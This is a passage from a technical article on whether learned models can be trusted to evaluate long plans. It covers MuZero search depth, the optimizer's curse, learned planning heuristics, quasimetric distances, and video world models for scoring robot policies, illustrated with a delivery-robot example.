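where P is the probability that the policy gives the action, known as the policy prior. Q is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and c is about 1.25 for searches of this size. Suppose the delivery robot used MuZero, and its search had visited three actions 25 times in total.

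| Action | Q | Prior P | Visits | Result with this prior | Result with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 0.60 | 0.70 | 19 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Call the lift | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Cross the courtyard | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.69 |

The courtyard has the highest average score so far, but the next simulation takes the corridor because the corridor's prior is much higher. With equal priors, the next simulation would take the courtyard.

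When the simulations are finished, the program picks a move at random, with more-visited moves more likely to be chosen. It then observes the real result and starts a new search, as in model predictive control.

The depth of the tree depends on how the search distributes its simulations. *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured the depth for ordinary MuZero on 26 Atari games with 50 simulations per move. The average depth was 14.5 actions, almost three times the five steps MuZero is usually trained on, and the maximum depth averaged 48.5. To reach that maximum, a search must spend nearly all 50 simulations extending a single line of play. With a discount factor of 0.997, the value estimate after 15 actions keeps 96% of its weight, so the score relies heavily on a hidden state well beyond the training length.

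### Plans unlike the training data

He and colleagues tested how accurate such models are on unfamiliar plans. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. For a given sequence of actions, they took the difference between the total reward the model predicted and the true total. This measures the error in the dynamics network's reward predictions and excludes the value estimate at the end.

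The longest sequences were as long as the training rollouts, at 10 actions for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. Errors were close to zero for short sequences but grew steadily as the sequences approached these lengths, even on the policy that had gathered the training data. A model trained with a value-equivalent loss is therefore not necessarily value-equivalent, even for the policy it has the most data on.

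He and colleagues then scored every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used models saved at one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other points. Each model was most accurate on the policy from the same point in training, and early models made large errors on later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If a model's estimate of a better policy is this inaccurate, searching longer with that model won't help find the policy.

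These errors come from unfamiliar plans, not from plans longer than the training rollouts. A model's results on these tests therefore don't show whether it would predict a familiar 50-action plan well or fail at step 11.

In one experiment that went past the training length, He and colleagues let the search look up to 16 actions ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the learned model. When every action had the same prior, the search had some success in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two games. When the policy prior guided it, the search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was small compared with what a perfect model allowed. In Breakout it never outperformed the policy. Because random rollouts differ from the training data in their actions as well as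 their length, this experiment can't show how much of the failure was due to length.

The policy prior helped partly because it kept the search among plans that the model could predict. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, the model's errors were smaller on plans explored with the policy prior than on those explored with equal priors. The prior therefore protects against model errors, but if the courtyard is the fastest route and the robot has rarely tried it, the prior will steer the search away from it.

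### Hidden states after 5, 10 and 20 steps

In *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) ran MuZero's model well past its training length. They trained agents on a version of Gomoku (five in a row), 9×9 Go, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, unrolling the model for five steps during training in every game. They also added a decoder to turn the model's hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen, and compared these pictures with the real game after 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 predicted steps.

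In Go, the decoded boards were accurate for a few steps but blurry by step 20. Breakout had more mistakes, especially in the score, the paddle and the bricks, and they increased with every step. Guei and colleagues also ran the model through entire games from the first move. The decoded Go positions still followed the real game, while in Breakout only predictions made from five steps earlier did.

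The decoder was trained only on states up to five steps ahead, so a blurry picture doesn't prove that the hidden state is useless. Guei and colleagues therefore also measured errors in the predicted policies, values and rewards over 500 games. These errors generally increased with the number of steps ahead, though they sometimes fell, and in Breakout they levelled off after about 100 steps. The predicted values were compared with the network's own estimates from the real screen or board, so if both estimates make the same mistake, the measured error is zero.

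Guei and colleagues also compared MuZero's values with true results. MuZero's search can continue after a game has ended because the program has no rule for stopping there. In Gomoku, where games usually last 30 to 40 moves, they ran the model from the first move past the end of the game. Its values still matched the true winner for about 10 steps after the end, then became inaccurate. This is good evidence that a learned evaluator can be accurate at several times its training length. But these values were for games that had already been won, and values for undecided positions may be much harder to get right.

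### Choosing the best of many scores

Even if the evaluator is right on average, picking the plan with the best score adds a further error, because the best score tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general. Its first example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options with a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, instead of zero.

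The inflation grows with the number of options. Suppose the delivery robot compares plans that would all take exactly 40 minutes, and its scores have errors with a standard deviation of one minute.

| Number of plans | Average inflation of the best score, in standard deviations | Average predicted time for the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 38.5 minutes |
| 100 | 2.5 | 37.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 36.8 minutes |

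The evaluator could be right on average when the engineers test it on randomly chosen plans, and the robot would still arrive late day after day, because the search keeps choosing plans that the evaluator scored too favourably.

The inflation is smaller when plans share part of their error, as two routes that use the same slow lift do, because the shared part doesn't affect which plan wins. It is also smaller when the true values are far apart, because errors are then less likely to decide the winner. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced some wrong figures for this case, but the pattern remained.

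If all 40-minute plans are equally good, the inflated score doesn't make the choice worse, but it can when errors grow with plan length. Suppose the robot compares 10 short plans, whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of one minute, and 10 long plans, whose errors have a standard deviation of two minutes. All 20 would actually take 40 minutes. A numerical calculation gives a long plan an 89% chance of having the best score. With 100 plans of each kind, the chance is over 99%. With one of each, it is 50%, so the preference for long plans comes entirely from searching through many candidates. With 10 or 100 of each, a long plan would still usually have the best score even if every long plan were a minute slower than the short ones.

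For MuZero, the problem is likely to be worst among sequences that the agent would rarely choose, where He and colleagues found the largest errors. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still lists as a limitation of MuZero that model errors can bias the search over long horizons.

### Averaging over the tree

MuZero averages the scores of all the simulations that pass through an action, and its final choice depends on the number of visits rather than simply on which plan scored highest. Guei and colleagues tested whether errors cancel in such an average by averaging predicted values over 1, 15 and 30 successive states, which roughly match the depth of the tree with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations in Go and Gomoku. In both games, the average had a much smaller error than single predictions, apparently because some values were too high and others too low.

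Averaging made little difference in Pong, where the predictions erred consistently in one direction. If N errors have the same standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The average of 16 independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, has a standard deviation of 0.25σ. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.73σ, and no number of simulations can bring it below about 0.71σ. Errors in the same part of the tree are probably correlated, because the states there come from the same earlier hidden states.

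Guei and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why the search can work despite inaccurate values. Tree search with accurate values eventually settles on the best action, and random errors don't change this if their average for each action goes to zero. But the argument assumes that errors cancel out in this way, as they observed in Go and Gomoku, so it can't show that errors will cancel in another environment.

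A correlated error changes the choice of action only if it affects one branch more than another. Suppose the robot's model predicts shorter and shorter lift rides as the plan goes on. Every deep simulation through the lift would then score too high, and averaging them would not remove the error. The selection formula would also send more simulations to that branch because its average is high.

### Playing strength with larger searches

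Researchers have found that a larger search can make MuZero stronger, as we would expect if averaging removes most of the error. They have also found that it can eventually make MuZero weaker, as we would expect if selection and accumulated errors dominate.

| Study | Game | Simulations per move in training | Effect of larger searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser and colleagues | Go | 800 | Stronger, with searches up to about 100 times as long |
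| Schrittwieser and colleagues | 57 Atari games | 50 | Best at about 100 simulations, then slightly weaker |
| Guei and colleagues | 9×9 Go and Gomoku | 16 | Stronger |
| Guei and colleagues | Pong | 18 | No change |
| Guei and colleagues | Breakout and Ms. Pacman | 18 | Weaker after thousands of simulations |

The Go result is the best evidence that a model trained on five steps can support a much larger search. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with AlphaZero at each search time, and MuZero's learned model did as well as AlphaZero's perfect one. But a search 100 times as long looks much less than 100 times as far ahead. In the board games Guei and colleagues studied, raising the number of simulations from 400 to more than 10,000 only doubled the average search depth, from about 15 to 30.

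The Pong agent already achieved the best possible score, so we can't learn much about the model from Pong. For Breakout and Ms. Pacman, Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated value errors may eventually harm the search. The poor quality of the decoded pictures in Breakout is consistent with this, but Guei and colleagues didn't run the same large searches with a perfect model to rule out other causes.

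Strong play also doesn't prove that the deep scores are accurate. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that their Atari agents did well with a single simulation, when the policy network alone chooses the move. They also cite earlier work which found that searching at test time added little to a trained policy in most environments. An agent can therefore play well even if its scores for 15-action plans are inaccurate, as long as the policy is good and the search doesn't override it too often.

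Huang and colleagues made the search deeper without running more simulations. Their program, OptionZero, learns short action sequences called options, and its dynamics network can predict the result of a whole option in one step. On the same 26 Atari games, they measured scores on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%.

| Longest option | Average search depth | Average score |
|---|---|---|
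| 1 action (ordinary MuZero) | 14.5 | 923% |
| 3 actions | 20.7 | 1,054% |
| 6 actions | 24.9 | 1,026% |

Some of the improvement came from carrying out whole options in the game. When Huang and colleagues used options of up to 3 actions only within the search, the average score was 1,008%, so deeper search accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Results varied between games. In Bank Heist, the score fell from 1,098 points to 950 and then 907 as options got longer, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the dynamics being harder to learn when there are many possible options.

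OptionZero suggests that planning further ahead is useful when the model needs fewer predictions to look that far. But it isn't a clean test of length generalisation, because training with options also makes the training rollouts cover more actions.

### Adjusting scores for their uncertainty

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each score towards the typical value and moves less certain scores further. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who co-wrote a similar 2007 paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian methods. These methods estimate the typical value from the options themselves.

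Suppose the robot's plans take 40 minutes on average, and their true times vary with a standard deviation of τ = 3 minutes. If a plan's score has an error with standard deviation σ, and both distributions are normal, the best estimate of its true time is

40 + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (score − 40)

A short plan with σ = 1 and a long plan with σ = 4 might both score 34 minutes. The corrected estimates are 34.6 minutes for the short plan and 37.8 for the long one, so the robot should take the short one. If the engineers assumed σ was 1 for both, the plans would still be tied after the correction. They can measure σ for plans within the validation horizon, but for longer plans they would have to guess how quickly σ grows.

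## Estimates of remaining distance trained on nearby goals

A robot that always moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimated remaining distance doesn't have to simulate a whole 50-action delivery. Each new estimate starts from the robot's actual position, so errors don't compound as they do in a rollout. But researchers usually know the exact remaining distance only for states near the goal, and a network trained on those states has to guide the robot from much further away.

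### How a graph network estimates cost-to-go

The training examples usually come from a conventional planner that finds the shortest plan. If that plan has nine actions, the starting state has a cost-to-go of nine, the next state eight, and so on. Gros and colleagues gave their planner up to 20 minutes and 64 GB of memory per problem and discarded any it couldn't solve, so their networks trained only on small problems.

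The network then has to accept larger problems, with more objects than it has ever seen. Graph neural networks can do this because they work on a list of facts, such as "the robot is at the dock" or "the dock is next to corridor 1", and can process any number of them. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies for Classical Planning*, describe the steps:

1. Every object starts with a list of zeros.
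2. For each fact, a small network takes the lists of the objects involved and produces a message for each of them. Facts of the same type share the same small network.
3. For each object, the messages are merged by taking roughly the largest value at each position, and another small network uses the result to update the object's list.
4. After 30 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the lists of all objects are added together, and a final network turns the total into one number, the estimated cost-to-go.

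A building with 500 corridor sections needs no more weights than one with five, because every "next to" fact goes through the same small network. But information travels only one fact per round. On a route of 100 corridor sections, the middle ones are more than 30 facts from either end, so their lists can't show that they lie on the route. The network will still produce an estimate, but it can't do so by counting the sections.

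### Why order matters more than accuracy

A robot that moves to the neighbour with the lowest estimate needs only the right neighbour to score lowest. Many learning methods discount future costs, which makes long distances look shorter than they are. With a discount factor of 0.95, a true distance of d actions becomes (1 − 0.95^d)/0.05. Suppose a network has learned these discounted distances, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot must choose between a neighbour one action closer to the goal and a neighbour one action further away.

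| True distance | Discounted distance | Closer neighbour | Further neighbour | Chance of choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.710 | 5.298 | almost zero |
| 50 | 18.5 | 18.380 | 18.538 | 13% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 19.875 | 19.888 | 47% |

At 50 actions the estimate is more than 31 actions too low, yet the robot still chooses correctly 87% of the time. At 100 actions the robot's choices are close to guesses, because the two neighbours' scores are so similar that a small error can reverse their order. The last two rows may overstate how often the robot chooses correctly, because the table assumes the same random error at every distance, whereas *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* notes that the cost-to-go is generally harder to predict for states further from the goal.

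*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) gives a condition for reaching the goal from any distance. The estimates must be zero at goal states and positive everywhere else, and the robot must always move to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate than its current one. The robot can then never return to an earlier state, so if the number of states is finite, it must eventually reach the goal. The condition would still hold if every estimate were doubled or squared.

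In Blocksworld, a planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Finding the shortest plan is intractable for large numbers of blocks, so we shouldn't expect a network to learn the exact distance to the goal for problems of every size. But a planner can always solve the problem by putting every block on the table, then building the required stacks from the bottom up. A network could therefore guide a planner through any Blocksworld problem without computing the length of the shortest plan.

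In *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021), Gehring, Asai and colleagues trained networks by trial and error on Blocksworld problems with 2 to 6 blocks and tested them on problems with 10 to 50. Each network learned a correction to a conventional heuristic. Greedy best-first search then used the corrected estimates to look for a plan, evaluating at most 100,000 states. The search solved 126 of the 250 test problems with one conventional heuristic alone, and an average of 187 with the learned correction.

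Some of that success comes from the conventional heuristic, which works at any size. Networks trained without a heuristic solved 73 of the problems on average, while a search with no guidance solved none. The corrections didn't always help. In Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages between cities, the same heuristic solved 106 of 250 problems without the correction and 54 with it.

In 2026, Gros and colleagues found that a network can be accurate on its training data and still guide a planner badly. They trained networks to estimate the total cost after each available action, which is faster than scoring every neighbouring state. In one design, the estimates for the actions in the planner's plans were off by only 0.54 on average. But the network often gave every action the same estimate, so the policy chose almost at random.

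Gros and colleagues then added a penalty that pushed the estimate for every other action to at least one more than the true cost of the planner's choice. The average error rose slightly, to 0.70, but the average gap between the estimates for the planner's action and the others grew from 0.71 to 4.69. The largest problems the policy could handle grew from 5 objects to 54 in Blocksworld, and from 46 to 100, the maximum tested, in Transport. In two other network designs, the penalty improved both the accuracy of the estimates and how well they guided the policy.

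The best of these policies solved 60% of the test problems from a 2023 planning competition, averaged over seven domains. LAMA-first, a strong conventional planner, solved 55% under the same one-minute limit, though it was about 20 percentage points ahead in two of the domains. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) reports policies that clearly outperform LAMA. Its policies can jump over several actions at once, which simplifies the choice at each step. *GADAR* (2026) trains a network to rank the available actions instead of estimating the remaining distance.

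### Larger problems and longer plans

These results mostly measure problem size in objects, which doesn't always track plan length. In Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches and serving them to children, a problem with c children, t trays and s sandwiches has 3c + t + s + 3 objects. A problem with five children, one tray and five sandwiches therefore has 24. Adding ten trays brings the total to 34, but the old plan still works, so the shortest plan is no longer than before. Adding two children and two sandwiches instead brings the total to only 32 but requires more actions.

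The number of objects and the length of the plan can also change independently for the delivery robot. Existing deliveries get no longer when a new row of desks is added, and a request to visit ten existing desks in a fixed order makes the plan much longer with no new objects.

The best policy from the 2026 work solved 79% of the competition's Blocksworld problems, compared with 57% for LAMA-first, and its plans averaged 232 actions. So a learned estimate can guide a planner through hundreds of actions, at least in this domain.

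### Validation sets that grow

Gros and colleagues (2025) chose among versions of a network using either a fixed validation set or one that grew. In most domains, the fixed set contained 12 problems that were one to three objects larger than the largest training problem. If two versions both solve all 12, the set can't show which will do better on larger problems.

The growing set starts with problems that have one more object than the largest training problem. It has ten new problems at each size and continues until a version solves fewer than 30% of the ten. The version's score is the sum of its success rates across these sizes. Scoring versions this way took about eight times as long as measuring success on the fixed set. Gros and colleagues warn against letting training and validation sizes overlap, because the winning version may then have learned to generalise only up to the largest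 size the two sets share.

They then tested the chosen versions on newly generated problems. New problems matter because the best of 100 versions probably did well on its validation set partly by luck, much as the best-scoring of many plans tends to have an inflated score. At each size, they added problems until they were 90% confident that the measured success rate was within 5 percentage points of the true one. By the standard formula, that takes about 270 problems when the success rate is 50% and about 100 when it is 90%. They stopped testing when the success rate fell below 30% at two sizes in a row.

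The table shows the largest problem each chosen version could handle by this standard. The last column gives the most actions a plan could have at the size reached with the growing set.

| Domain | Largest training problem | Chosen by agreement with planner | Chosen by success on fixed set | Chosen by success on growing set | Action limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 14 | 56 | 24 | 59 | 179 |
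| Ferry | 15 | 107 | 57 | 148 | 226 |
| Satellite | 15 | 25 | 27 | 32 | 71 |
| Transport | 15 | 23 | 37 | 67 | 100 |
| Childsnack | 15 | 67 | 54 | 95 | 110 |
| Rovers | 17 | 15 | 27 | 32 | 92 |
| Gripper | 15 | 40 | 27 | 74 | 134 |
| Visitall | 49 | 64 | 196 | 484 | 598 |
| Logistics | 15 | 13 | 15 | 29 | 56 |

In four of the nine domains, choosing a policy by its success on the fixed set worked worse than choosing by agreement with the planner. In Blocksworld, it led to a version that could handle only 24 objects, although the same training run had produced one that could handle 59. The size of problem a policy could handle also depended heavily on the domain. The best Ferry policy solved problems almost ten times as large as its training problems, while the best Logistics policy solved problems not quite twice as large. Gros and colleagues left out Floortile, where none of their networks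 solved anything, and Spanner and Miconic, where every policy solved everything.

Earlier studies had mostly used test sets from planning competitions, which made it hard to see how performance changed with problem size. The 2023 Blocksworld set typically has only one or two problems of each size, and none at some sizes. If a policy can solve 60% of problems at some size, it will solve both of two test problems 36% of the time and neither 16% of the time. In the competition results, success at most sizes was therefore either 0% or 100%, with no clear trend. When Gros and colleagues generated enough problems, they found that the same policy's success fell steadily as the number of blocks rose.

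The largest size a policy reaches is also a poor guide to how well it does on smaller problems. Gros and colleagues compare two Blocksworld policies, one that reached 33 objects and another that reached 19. The second had the higher sum of success rates across all sizes, so it would be the better choice for problems with fewer than 20 objects.

A growing validation set extends the validation horizon but doesn't remove it. The Transport policy's success rate had already fallen to around 30% at 67 objects, and there is no measurement at 200. Measured in actions, the horizon may also be much shorter than the number of objects suggests. When choosing the Transport policy, Gros and colleagues stopped every run after 33 actions, regardless of the number of objects. The final test allowed up to 100 actions at 67 objects, but the successful plans may have been much shorter.

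The delivery robot's engineers would also find it hard to enlarge a validation set, because every new problem would require a real delivery or a simulator they trust.

### Distances that add up through waypoints

Another approach is to give the network a property that true distances always have. If w is any state on the way from s to g, or even a detour, then

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

If the robot needs 8 actions to get from the loading dock to the lift lobby and 9 from the lobby to desk 214, it needs at most 17 from the dock to the desk. This is the triangle inequality. The distance back may be different, for example because of a one-way fire door. Distances that obey the triangle inequality but can depend on direction are called quasimetrics.

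An ordinary network trained on the two legs separately could still estimate 40 actions for the whole route. A quasimetric network prevents this by turning each state into a list of numbers and calculating distances with a formula that obeys the triangle inequality whatever the numbers are. One such formula takes the largest drop from a number in the first list to its counterpart in the second. If the dock, lobby and desk had the numbers 17, 9 and 0, the drops would be 8 from dock to lobby, 9 from lobby to desk and 17 from dock to desk.

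In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) ask when a policy trained on nearby goals will also succeed at distant ones. They call a policy planning invariant if it takes the same action when heading for a distant goal as when heading for a waypoint on the way there. If the lobby lies on the shortest route from the dock to desk 214, a planning-invariant robot at the dock would take the same first action whether its goal was the lobby or the desk. They prove that a policy that minimises a quasimetric distance can always have this property if it breaks ties in the right way.

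Their main theorem is that if such a policy acts optimally whenever the goal is less than some distance c away, it acts optimally for every goal. If c is 10 actions and the goal is 18 actions away, the waypoint halfway along the shortest route is 9 actions away. The robot takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint, and it acts optimally for the waypoint by assumption. The policy is therefore optimal for goals up to 20 actions away, and the same argument extends this to 40 and then 80.

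The theorem assumes that the policy is optimal for nearby goals from every starting state, so training in one building doesn't satisfy the assumption for another. Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude unseen states from their analysis. Their theorem applies to new combinations of familiar starts and goals.

The argument also requires a waypoint at which the two legs add up exactly to the whole distance, which the triangle inequality alone doesn't guarantee. Suppose an evaluator gives the true distance for goals up to 10 actions away and 10 for everything further. These distances obey the inequality, and the robot would reach every nearby goal by the shortest route. But with a goal 50 actions away, every neighbouring state would get a distance of 10, so the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

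*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method that counters this problem. The method keeps the estimated distance across each recorded action close to the true distance while pushing all other estimates as high as possible. The triangle inequality prevents the estimate between any two states from exceeding the length of the shortest recorded route between them, so a perfect solution would give exactly that length.

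The guarantee may not hold in practice, because it assumes a network that can represent any quasimetric almost exactly (*Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The method also weakens the push on large distances, so the longest routes have the least influence on training. The quasimetric structure doesn't encode which moves are physically possible or which paths are blocked (*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, 2026). If the courtyard gate closes at six and the log contains only daytime deliveries, the network could still recommend the courtyard at seven.

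### How far nearby success carries

Myers and colleagues first tested their theory in a small maze. They recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each, in which only 14% of all start-goal pairs appeared together. They estimated distances from these walks, then repeatedly replaced each distance with the shortest total through any waypoint. A policy using the corrected distances did almost as well on distant goals as on nearby ones. They acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the correction closely resembles a standard shortest-path algorithm.

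They then trained neural networks in the same maze and measured η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. A quasimetric network had an η of about 0.8, while networks that used the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers had about 0.5. Going from 10 actions to 50 takes about 2.3 doublings, so if every network always succeeds at 10 actions and η stays the same, the quasimetric network would succeed about 60% of the time at 50 actions and the others about 20%.

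Myers and colleagues also show that the success rates at all distances sum to infinity if η is at least 0.5, because each doubling covers twice as many distances as the last. They describe the potential reach of such a policy as infinite, but its success rate still falls each time the distance doubles.

Results from harder environments don't support the assumption that η is constant. In two such environments, Myers and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals up to 10 metres away, then measured how much of the robots' success remained when the distance doubled.

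| Distance doubled | Four-legged robot in a maze, quasimetric | Four-legged robot in a maze, standard | Humanoid, quasimetric | Humanoid, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 to 30 m | 93% | 10% | 69% | 60% |
| 25 to 50 m | 25% | 0% | 24% | 16% |

The quasimetric network was better at every distance beyond the training range, but the 93% measured between 15 and 30 metres was a poor predictor of the result at the next doubling of distance. The tests also show that planning invariance isn't enough without the base case. A policy that acts at random is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores its goal, but it rarely reaches even nearby goals.

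Later that year, *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) combined a quasimetric network with longer training targets. Training compares each state with waypoints many steps later as well as with the next state. They trained on recorded movements only 4 metres long and tested a four-legged robot in mazes of increasing size. The largest maze took up to 4,000 steps to cross, and theirs was the only one of four methods that ever succeeded there.

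That is an impressive distance to generalise over, but the method succeeds too rarely to be reliable. In a large humanoid maze that Zheng and colleagues used to compare design choices, their method reached 26.5% of its goals. When they trained it only on next states, it reached none, even though it was still a quasimetric network. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that the method relies on stronger assumptions about the structure of distances than simpler methods do, and can perform worse when those assumptions are wrong.

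### Cutting a long plan into segments

Following the waypoint argument, engineers could cut a 50-action plan into five 10-action segments and check each one separately with an evaluator validated only up to 10 actions. If each segment succeeds in 95% of tests, and failures are independent, the whole plan should succeed about 77% of the time.

This calculation assumes that every segment starts in the kind of state where the engineers tested it. Suppose they measured 8 actions from the dock to the lift lobby and 9 from the lobby to desk 214. The first leg ends on the public side of a glass door in the lobby, but tests of the second leg always started on the staff side, and getting round the door takes 12 actions. If w′ is the state where the first leg ends and w is the state where the second leg starts, the triangle inequality gives

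d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w′) + d(w′, w) + d(w, g) = 8 + 12 + 9 = 29

The two validated scores add up to 17, but this total leaves out the join, which nobody measured. If each of the four joins in the 50-action plan has a 10% chance of failing, the plan's chance of success falls from 77% to 51%.

Some joins can't be repaired with a few extra actions. Suppose again that the robot has to collect a key from reception at action 2 to open the mailroom at action 40. If the goal of the first segment is to reach the lift lobby, the quickest way is to skip reception, and the segment passes its test. The mailroom segment also passes, because the engineers hand the robot a key before testing it. Each of the five segments works on its own, but the complete delivery fails every time. Limited resources cause similar failures. A robot that starts each 13-minute segment with a full 60-minute battery finishes it easily,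 but the five segments together take 65 minutes.

Zheng and colleagues ran a real test of this kind with a robot arm. The training data contained only single tasks, such as putting one object on a plate, and the tests combined up to four of them. Two competing methods did well on single tasks but made less progress as the sequences got longer. On the two hardest tests, moving four objects in a row and opening a drawer before putting something in it, only two of the four methods ever completed the whole sequence. A longer sequence also has more tasks that can fail, and the experiment doesn't separate those failures from failures in moving from one task to the next. But it does show that methods with similar scores on single tasks can differ greatly on sequences.

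Validated segments are therefore not safe to rely on when nobody has tested the joins between them. The engineers can test many of these joins without running the whole plan, by cutting it a second time at actions 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45, so that each original join falls in the middle of a 10-action segment. Testing the new segments would reveal the problem with the lobby door, but not the missing key, because no 10-action segment includes both reception and the mailroom. To catch the missing key, the engineers would have to list what each segment needs at its start, such as a key and enough charge, and check that the earlier segments provide it. They could still miss any requirement they didn't think to list.

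## Learned simulators that play plans out in video or text

The engineers could check the joins between segments more easily if they could see the whole delivery without running it. Some learned simulators now generate video of what a robot's cameras would record. Others are language models that write what a web page or text game would return after each action. Both produce the same kind of observation as the real environment, so an existing policy can act inside them.

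### How a video model plays out a plan

Suppose the delivery robot has an arm, and its policy chooses arm movements from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the parcel on the shelf". To estimate how often the policy succeeds, the engineers start from a real photograph of the scene and repeat three steps:

1. The policy takes the latest image and the instruction and chooses a chunk of actions, perhaps one second of movement.
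2. The video model takes the recent images and this chunk of actions, and generates the images that the cameras would record during that second.
3. The last generated image goes back to the policy, which chooses the next chunk.

After a fixed number of chunks, a person or a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) judges whether the video shows a success. The policy's score is its success rate over many starting photographs.

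Most of these video models use diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in stages until a picture remains. Errors compound from one chunk of video to the next, as they do from step to step in a one-step model, and they also affect what the policy does next. Two video models can therefore lead the same policy to take different actions, as *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) notes.

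Generating more frames at a time means fewer handovers between chunks of video, where errors can build up. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) described the first version of a simulator now known as WorldGym. The robot arm in its videos matched real recordings better when the simulator generated nine frames at a time than when it generated one or 19.

Memory also helps. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave its model seven earlier frames, spaced one or two seconds apart, along with the arm's position in each. When the arm returns to an earlier position, the model can reuse what the camera showed there. But the seven frames reach back 14 seconds at most, so by the end of a 20-second run they are all images the model generated itself.

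### Errors from the simulator and from the judge

A wrong score can come from the video model or from whoever judges the video. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of real runs. The video model shows a success in 80% of the cases where the real robot would succeed, and in 10% of the cases where it would fail. The judge accepts 81% of the videos that show a success and 5% of those that show a failure. Then

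videos that show a success = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 59%

videos that the judge accepts = 0.59 × 0.81 + 0.41 × 0.05 = 50%

The score is 20 points too low. But if these error rates are the same for every policy, the score is always 0.126 + 0.532 × the true success rate, so the differences between policies shrink by about half, and better policies still score higher.

The order of the policies can change when the error rates depend on the policy. Suppose a second policy succeeds in 80% of real runs because it tries again whenever it drops the parcel. Its runs are longer, and the video model reproduces only half of its successes. It scores 37%, well below the worse policy's 50%. Guo and colleagues saw a similar problem, where their simulator sometimes didn't capture real policies' tendency to keep retrying after a failed attempt.

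The 81% in this example comes from a test by Quevedo and colleagues that used the language model GPT-4o as the judge. The judge accepted 95% of successful runs from a software simulator and 81% of successful runs by a real robot, and it rarely accepted a failure. An earlier version, which received only the first and last frames, was right in 59% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of task. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reports that WorldGym's released code gives the judge three frames from a 40-frame run, so the judge would have no evidence if the gripper passed through the parcel between two of those frames.

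*World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains policies inside WorldGym, collects five verdicts on each run and takes the majority. If a judge wrongly rejected 19% of successes and its mistakes were independent, a majority of five would wrongly reject only 5%. But all five verdicts are based on the same video, so voting can't correct a mistake caused by missing or misleading images. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* trains one model to generate both the images and an indicator of success, so it needs no separate judge. A single error in that model can produce both a false image and a false verdict.

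### Comparisons with real robots

Guo and colleagues trained their model on 95,599 recorded robot runs, about a fifth of them failures. During training, it predicted one-second chunks of 15 actions each. To evaluate policies, they ran it for 20 chunks in a row, about 20 times the training length. They tested three policies on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a laptop, and people judged the results. Averaging their figures over the seven tasks gives the following success rates.

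| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Simulated as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% | 19% | 56% |
| π0-FAST | 48% | 29% | 61% |
| π0.5 | 76% | 49% | 64% |

The simulated rates are much too low, but by similar proportions, so the order of the policies is right. The order is also mostly right within each task. Of the 21 pairs of policies tested on the same task, the simulator put 18 in the right order and reversed none. The other three were tied in the simulator, and one of those was also tied in reality.

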